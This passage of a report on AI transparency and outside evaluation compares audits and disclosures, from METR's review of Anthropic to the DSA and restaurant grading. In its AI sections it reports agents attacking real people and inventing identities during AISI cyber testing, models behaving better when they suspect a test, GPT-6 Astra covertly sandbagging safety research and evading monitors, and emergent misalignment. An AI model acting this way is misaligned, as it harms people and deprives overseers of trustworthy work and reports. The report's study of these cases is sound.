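#### Two versions of the August report

METR also compared the public August report with a private version. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added, in a sentence the public did not see, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that other private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times on one leading indicator, Brinsa reports.

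In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not plainly false, but it gave readers a firm "not yet" when the company privately had doubts. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

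The published report clearly helped in this case because it contained a claim specific enough to dispute. If Anthropic had written only that AI was "a significant help" to its researchers, METR would have had no public number to compare with the private one.

#### What readers had to take on trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say where Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers.

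Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not most of what persuaded METR. Cotra notes that the reasons for attributing the current acceleration mainly to AI are also missing. She works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the unredacted report.

Cotra tried a consistency check that outsiders can still do. She assumed that extra compute normally supplies half of all progress and better software the other half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Software improvements depend on both researchers' work and experiments. In a simple model where those matter equally and the compute available for experiments stays fixed, researchers must work nine times as fast to triple the rate of improvement. Cotra allows for a range of about four to nine times, and suggests about ten after accounting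 for ideas becoming harder to find.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to the estimate from Cotra's model, but it is weak confirmation because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's model depends heavily on its assumptions.

METR was also unable to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part of the plan midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish similar information every two weeks, and the episode suggests that even a company willing to host evaluators may resist their proposal.

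#### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to go faster.

Days before METR published its report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after the report, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The reason it gave was its expectations of future models, not anything it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have sped up the change, but the earlier filing shows that Anthropic was already close to making it.

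A review from May 2026 led more directly to corrections. METR (2026) examined the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic based part of this argument on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that the evidence did not support the conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

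### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

In the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, a separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, during a routine test of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to learn what they could do if someone misused them.

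On 28 July the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute counted 19 instances across the two models in which agents had acted against real people and organisations, and knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had made this public by 6 August, when Dunton (2026) reported it in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

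AISI's staff had relied on the common assumption that a model trained to behave well would not need to be told to leave real people alone, although they had not set out to check a company's claim about honesty. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for such models. AISI also admitted that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme methods.

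That admission left two possible explanations. The model might have mistaken real people for part of the exercise, or it might have known they were real and attacked anyway. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the scenario with Mythos 5. In some versions AISI told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. When AISI asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

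The replays are evidence against the explanations that the model was simply confused about the target or didn't know the conduct was wrong. They don't show how the model would behave with its usual safeguards or with a task it could solve.

AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate may mean that the models behave better, or that they behave well when they suspect a test. An evaluator who could study only conversations would struggle to tell which.

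*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic's own account, published the same month, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The two accounts are more convincing together than either would be alone, because AISI disclosed its own mistakes in the faulty test and Anthropic criticised its own model, though each had reason to blame the other.

AISI discovered the problem by monitoring its network, not from a published report. AISI's access mattered because ordinary customers cannot switch off a model's safety filters. The replays required running the model repeatedly, but used far less compute than a training run.

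### Studies that used ordinary access

Researchers without special access have also found serious problems, including some in claims that companies used to promote their models.

#### OpenAI's score on a mathematics test

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which built the test with OpenAI's funding, tested the public version of o3 when it came out in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

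Epoch's lower score didn't prove that OpenAI had lied. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better tools, and that the two tests used somewhat different sets of problems. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score close to Epoch's. An OpenAI employee then explained that the company had adjusted the released model for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested o3 in December, confirmed that the public model was different.

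OpenAI had published a figure that Epoch could check. To do so, Epoch needed only an account and enough credit to run a few hundred problems, although it also had the private test questions. Its result showed customers that the product on sale did not match the performance OpenAI had advertised.

#### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena is a popular ranking in which people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. AI developers often cite their models' rankings in announcements. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, using public records and some data that the AI company Cohere had received as a competitor.

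"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This practice can raise a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will, on average, be about 20 points above the versions' true level.

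Errors of that size are realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069.

The study needed little compute. Most of it was data analysis, and in the largest experiment the researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model to see how much Arena data would help. When trained on a larger share of Arena data, the model won about twice as often on a related automated test. This does not show that it would have risen as far in the Arena ranking, which is based on human votes.

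LMArena, which ran the ranking, disputed several of the study's figures and its simulation of how much private testing raises scores. It argued that testing before release helps developers find the version people like best, and that publishing scores for models nobody can use makes no sense. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking.

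Meta had already said in its announcement that the high-ranking model was an "experimental chat version", and the version it released ranked far lower when LMArena added it. IBM later disclosed that it can withhold early leaderboard results, which is further evidence that such arrangements exist. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a tiny fraction of the votes could change which model came first. A company's claim to top the ranking is therefore weak evidence that its model is better than the next few.

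#### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment* reports that the model then sometimes behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising the idea of AI ruling over humans or giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave bad answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

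The researchers also trained a version on similar code, but in these examples the user had asked for insecure code for a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone did not cause the effect. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

Anyone with a paid account could fine-tune GPT-4o, and OpenAI's chips did the work. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the training set came to 3 million tokens, or about $75 at OpenAI's price of $25 per million. The researchers repeated the experiment on open models, including one with 32 billion parameters. On the same assumption, that takes:

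6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^6 ≈ 5.8 × 10^17 operations

The research group with four A100s would need about 20 minutes with the chips running at 40% of their top speed. Testing the results and training comparison models would take longer, but an ordinary laboratory could do the whole study.

Other groups soon confirmed and extended the finding. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified patterns inside the model that drove the behaviour, and found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse it.

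Academics found the problem through a public service, without needing a transparency report, and the developer could examine its model's internal activity to help explain it. There was no specific claim to refute, but the result weakened any general assurance that safety training would survive fine-tuning by customers.

### A problem OpenAI reported itself

Some problems become public only because the developer chooses to publish them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

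OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as capabilities research and about 10% when they were described as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right. Secretly doing poor work is the greater problem, because a researcher who receives it may conclude that a promising safety method has failed.

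OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI had partly warned of this in its earlier safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, where it disclosed that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, at least when testers told them to try. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both statements are compatible with the November finding, since doing a task badly may not break any explicit restriction, but the overview gave readers little reason to expect that finding.

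A university group with an account could have run the basic experiment if it had thought to look for this behaviour. The experiment needs only pairs of similar tasks and enough queries to detect a gap of six percentage points. But OpenAI's staff noticed the behaviour while using the model for real safety research, and few outsiders do such work on the same scale. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, which outsiders could not have measured without saved versions of the model from different stages of training. Even with those versions, OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

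The disclosure gives independent researchers something specific to test on later models. But it is poor evidence of how much else companies know, because OpenAI chose to investigate and to publish.

### The open letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside organisations to place evaluators inside frontier developers. On 18 September more than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, replied in AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter cites posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories welcomed the idea but set five conditions for taking the results seriously.

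METR's assessment of Anthropic had started five weeks before the letter, so nobody designed it to meet these conditions. It is still the best available case to compare with them:

| Condition | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| **Independence:** evaluators control their own text, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no reward that depends on their findings | Mostly met. METR took no payment and controlled its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. |
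| **Different viewpoints:** companies host several organisations with different expertise | Not met by this project alone, although METR did report that its team was not unanimous. |
| **Transparency:** evaluators can publish findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions to protect a few critical interests | Partly met. METR could disclose that redactions existed, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public. |
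| **Protection from retaliation:** companies cannot punish unflattering findings, and funding is secure | Doubtful. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. |
| **Access:** evaluators see what highly privileged employees doing similar work can see | Not fully met. Anthropic could refuse requests. |

The third condition may be the hardest to apply. The letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property and public safety, and Anthropic could argue that details about speeding up AI research fall under both. A company could then follow the letter's wording and still remove most of the evidence. A time limit on redactions would help, since the details should lose commercial value as methods change, but readers need the evidence while the model is in use.

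Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain influence and perhaps money if companies accepted their conditions. That is a reason to examine the conditions critically, but most of the conditions would make it harder for evaluators to do favours for companies. The signatories describe embedding as an addition to public transparency and wider research access, not a substitute.

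Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published six days after the letter, discusses how to make the results useful now that key companies have committed to giving outsiders access. A company can truthfully say that it gave outsiders access even when that access produces little usable evidence. An evaluator may sit in the same office as the safety team and still be unable to query the relevant model, as happened to METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. An evaluator may also see strong evidence but be unable to show it to anyone else.

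METR's assessment of Anthropic falls between these extremes. It gave METR evidence, but it gave the public some evidence and a great deal of expert testimony. That testimony has some value because METR took no payment, and more because it includes a public disagreement with Anthropic. But readers cannot use it to find mistakes in METR's reasoning. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report from Anthropic, which would at least let Congress examine the evidence too.

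#### Practice since the commitments

The terms of access have improved in some respects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, explains that the METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted the review. The reviewers had started before Anthropic announced deeper access for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. For the November assessment, METR had much more data and the right to reveal that redactions had been made.

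The evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the internal system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found weaknesses in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as one way to write such conditions into agreements, and lists early uses of it in work by METR and two other evaluation groups, Transluce and SecureBio. Adopting a standard can strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations, but companies can still choose evaluators who ask for less. Illinois will require yearly audits, but it will not require them to meet these conditions.

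### Refused requests and unpublished failures

These cases show that outside checks can work, but not how often they do. Researchers who test a claim and find nothing wrong have a less interesting result, and some never write it up. If a hundred groups each checked one claim and five found errors, those five would probably make up most of the published cases.

Refusals are even harder to count. A company that turns down an evaluator produces no report or redactions, and often no public record of the request, so it can look less secretive than a company that allows only part of a project. The public only knows that Anthropic dropped the check on its compute because METR had already begun work and was free to mention it.

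The cases in which evaluators had inside access also come from a small group of evaluators. METR has worked on trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access and free use of their models. Its experience is valuable, but its published work cannot represent evaluators whom companies never invited. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing what they asked for, what they received and what the company refused.

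None of the cases needed a large computing cluster, which supports the view that access and information are often scarcer than compute for checking a particular claim. But the same selection effect applies here, because a study that needs thousands of chips will not appear among the successes if nobody outside the companies can afford to run it.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with much of what outsiders found in these cases, but their responses are also uneven evidence, because companies that choose to take part are more likely to agree.

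### The cases compared

| Case | Access | Compute | Finding | Response | Did a published report help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, 2026 | Internal data and staff, with no direct use of unreleased models | Free model use, mostly for data analysis | Progress about twice as fast as before; the August report understated it | Agreed with much of it, redacted most of the key evidence, later declared its threshold met | Yes, it gave a specific claim to compare with private data |
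| METR on Anthropic's February risk report, 2026 | The report and extra non-public material | Little or none for the review | Evidence too weak for the conclusion; one survey answer miscounted | METR expected a revised report | Yes, the report was the object of the check |
| AISI's July test, 2026 | Models with some safety filters off | Repeated agent runs | Agents acted against real people, even when told the target was real | Anthropic called its model's conduct severely dishonest | No, AISI noticed unusual network activity |
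| Epoch AI on o3, 2025 | Public model and private test questions | A few hundred problems | About 10%, compared with more than 25% announced | OpenAI said it had adjusted the released model for everyday use | Yes, it gave a score to check |
| *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025 | Public voting records and some of Cohere's data | Data analysis and small training runs | Companies could choose the best of many private results | LMArena disputed the figures and defended early testing | Partly, Meta had disclosed that it used an experimental version |
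| *Emergent Misalignment*, 2025 | Public fine-tuning service and open models | Minutes on four chips for one training run, plus tests | Training on insecure code caused harmful behaviour elsewhere | OpenAI studied the cause and found a way to reverse it | No |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | The developer's own | Matched coding tasks and tests at several stages of training | Worse work on safety research, without saying so | OpenAI published the problem but did not find its exact cause | It was the only public source of the finding |

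## Before-and-after studies of whether disclosure and outside audits change behaviour

A company that improves after an outside check might have improved anyway. Anthropic declared its threshold met five days after METR's report, but it had told investors before the report that this might happen soon. Researchers need a comparison group of similar companies that nobody checked to separate the effect of a check from other events at the time.

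The usual calculation, difference-in-differences, is a subtraction:

effect = change among checked companies − change among unchecked companies

Suppose a new law makes some developers publish more, and over the next year the average number of risk tests in their reports rises from 10 to 16. If the average for developers the law doesn't cover rose from 10 to 14 over the same year, the law added about two of the six extra tests. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed equally without the law, so it will be wrong if something else affects only one of them.

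### Why frontier AI offers almost no comparison group

There are few frontier developers, and most of the events that might have changed their conduct happened close together. In little more than a year, duties under EU and California law took effect, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of several companies endorsed embedded evaluators. A developer that improved its system cards in autumn 2026 could have been responding to any of these.

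Developers release the same models everywhere, so researchers cannot compare, for example, an OpenAI model sold in California with a different one sold in Texas. SB 53 imposes heavier duties on companies with higher revenue, but those companies also tend to have more staff, more products and more journalists watching them, which could also affect their behaviour. The developers that have hosted outside evaluators chose to do so rather than being assigned at random.

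Even with random assignment, having so few companies would make it hard to tell whether audits change behaviour. For example, a regulator might pick six of twelve developers by lottery and audit them, after which all six fix a certain problem, as do three of the other six. If those nine developers were going to fix the problem regardless, the lottery would still produce this apparently large effect about one time in eleven.

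### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

The closest study in AI concerns a much simpler technology, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three companies' products. They had tested the products in May 2017 on pictures of members of parliament, with similar numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people. IBM's product misclassified about 35% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies their results seven weeks before publication, then publicly named the companies.

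*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
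| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Rates for lighter-skinned men barely changed, but they were already close to zero.

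This is good evidence that the audit prompted the repairs, especially since IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker evidence. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that their data cannot show whether this happened. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so the audit had affected it too.

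In the follow-up, the researchers also measured an error rate of 16.97% for IBM's software on darker-skinned women. IBM had reported 3.46% on its own version of the test, but it had counted only the answers in which the software was at least 99% confident.

A good result on the re-test was weak evidence of how well the technology would work in other uses. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated 189 algorithms. Its tests included a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

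#### Would it work on a frontier developer?

Gender Shades was a favourable case for auditors. Anyone could buy access to the products, every photograph had a right answer, and the companies seem to have reduced the errors largely by collecting more varied training pictures, which also made the products better for customers. A frontier developer that learns its model can help someone build a weapon may have to delay a release or add filters that annoy paying users, so bad publicity may do less to change its behaviour.

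A re-test would also be harder to interpret. Software that labels photographs cannot recognise an audit, but the newer Claude models that attacked less often in AISI's replays also wrote more often that the scenario was a test. A frontier study would lack the weak comparison that Amazon and Kairos provided, because outsiders already test every leading model and publish the results by name.

### Social media reports

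AI transparency reports borrowed their format from social media, their nearest precedent. Some early reports contained revealing numbers. Bommasani and colleagues note that Google's first, in 2010, showed that Brazil made 398 requests to remove more than 19,000 items and that Google complied with 68 of the requests. But companies decided what to count and how, so a change from one year to the next could reflect either different conduct or a different counting method.

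The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to society, undergo independent audits and give researchers data, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, to the list of services these rules cover, so the law now applies to a frontier developer's best-known product.

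*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes the first reports under the DSA as having unclear methods and structures so inconsistent that readers could hardly compare platforms. Because of these faults, the Commission required platforms to use a common template from July 2025.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, tested the first reports to use it. Platforms have to disclose their moderation twice, as totals in a report and as individual records in a public database, so the researchers could compare the two. This table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms, in the second half of 2025:

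| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |

The number of actions in a platform's report should in principle match the number in its database entries, but YouTube's report gives about 175 times as many. All eight platforms in the study had problems. YouTube claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, and X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

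The data do not show which column is right or why they differ. Separate teams may have counted different things without intending to mislead. Trujillo and colleagues also could not measure whether the template had improved reporting, partly because the rules changed for every platform at once. AI researchers face the same obstacle. The template did let three people check 630 million records with software. Before that, researchers had compared the reports with the database by hand.

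### Researcher access to social media data

Companies have withdrawn access that they had voluntarily given researchers. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter ended its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, a year later. Meta has since agreed, subject to court approval, to new protections for American teenagers, and Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether they work. A before-and-after study needs data from both periods, which Meta holds. In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to access, as Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

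The DSA legally requires platforms to give researchers access to data. To measure how much researchers actually get, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used two fake accounts, one on Instagram and one on TikTok, to record more than 4,000 recommended posts during election campaigns in the United States and Germany. They then searched for the same posts with the tools that the platforms offer to approved academics, and found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

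Some of the most relevant material was missing. By the last check, 54% of the political posts in the TikTok sample were still online, compared with 79% of the others. The sample relied on only two accounts, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

Much of Instagram's gap came from a rule that allowed full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which would have excluded 49% of the posts. Meta lowered the limit to 1,000 in November 2024, which would exclude 11%, and to 100 a year later, which would exclude about 2%. The second cut came weeks after the Commission provisionally found Meta in breach of its duties to researchers. That finding may have prompted the second cut, but the first cut, which opened up far more posts, came almost a year before it.

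Researchers can also request internal data. A national regulator decides who qualifies, which avoids the conflict of interest in letting the platform decide, but the process has so far been very slow. *If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened in October 2025. The team waited about 80 working days for an answer, and its application failed on five of seven conditions. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that there were still no approvals in September.

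Enforcement has a better record of changing what platforms do. The European Commission has fined X €120 million for failings including poor access for researchers. After another investigation, Meta accepted binding commitments to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Meta has four months from 30 November 2026 to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

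### Restaurant hygiene grades

The best-known success story in disclosure research, the hygiene grades Los Angeles put in restaurant windows, also shows why comparison groups need to be chosen carefully. The claim that the grades reduced hospital admissions comes from a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999 and estimated that grading had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. The result influenced many later disclosure policies.

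*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the data and found that the result did not hold. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so hospital admissions in Los Angeles were unusually high and likely to fall whatever restaurants did.

As a simplified example, suppose admissions fall from 100 to 80 in Los Angeles but stay at 100 in the north of the state. Grading appears to have prevented 20 admissions. But if admissions also fall from 100 to 80 in a neighbouring county that changed nothing, comparing Los Angeles with that county gives an effect of zero. Ho and colleagues ran this kind of placebo test on other Southern California counties and found the same apparent effect in those that had not changed their grading.

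Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They still found a fall relative to central and northern California, but conceded that it was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Restaurant chains, for instance, could have raised their standards across the region. But the outbreak explains the same pattern, and the original 20% now looks like a poor estimate of grading's effect.

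The re-analysis doesn't prove that grading had no effect. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so the counts fluctuate widely. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that better study designs could miss even a substantial effect. Catastrophic AI incidents should be even rarer, so counting them will be close to useless for judging AI disclosure laws.

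Studies of customers' choices offer more evidence. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that after Yelp, a review site, posted San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to better ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants, shown while people were choosing where to eat, cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

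The reliability of restaurant grades depends on the inspections behind them. *Fudging the Nudge*, which draws on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, finds serious flaws in grading in practice. Grades in San Diego had become inflated, and inspectors in New York scored restaurants inconsistently.

Voluntary schemes give mixed results. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a grade online when Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to take part. In Los Angeles, the original study found that hygiene improved almost as much where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory, but restaurants in the voluntary areas may have expected display to become compulsory. AI companies may have had a similar motive when they published safety frameworks voluntarily, since legislators were debating whether to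 require them.

### Does AI reporting meet the conditions?

Disclosure worked best when readers could make direct comparisons. The Gender Shades audit tested every product on the same photographs. Frontier developers choose their own risk tests, so "low" risk can mean different things in different system cards. The transparency index lets readers compare companies only on how much they disclose. Experience with the DSA suggests that a common template for AI would help outsiders find mistakes, but would need precise definitions of what to count.

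Readers also need a reason to act. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant avoids getting ill, but a business that leaves a developer with weak safeguards gets almost no protection from a catastrophe, because the developer's other customers, or its own internal models, can still cause one. Customers may respond to disclosures about privacy or reliability, because those affect them directly. For catastrophic risk, the readers who matter are regulators, courts, insurers and investors, and AI disclosure laws should probably be written for them.

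False reports need to carry a penalty, and someone has to be able to detect them. AI law has made more progress on penalties than on detection. SB 53 provides for fines but gives officials no power to inspect a developer's models, whereas EU law allows both fines and inspections. Even heavy fines may not ensure accuracy, since social media platforms faced them and still filed figures that contradicted each other. The AI equivalent of the DSA's database would be a second source to compare with a system card, such as compute logs or an evaluator's own results.

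Regulators could also produce the missing evidence. Illinois will audit every large developer from 2028, leaving no unaudited ones for comparison, but an auditor could randomise commitments instead of companies. It might list 200 specific commitments from developers' safety frameworks, check a random half in the first year, and check all 200 in the second. If companies kept more of the commitments that the auditor had already checked, the second-year difference would estimate the effect of auditing. The study would face the problem that Jin and Leslie raised about Southern California, because a company that expects an audit may work harder to keep all its commitments. The estimate would then be too low.
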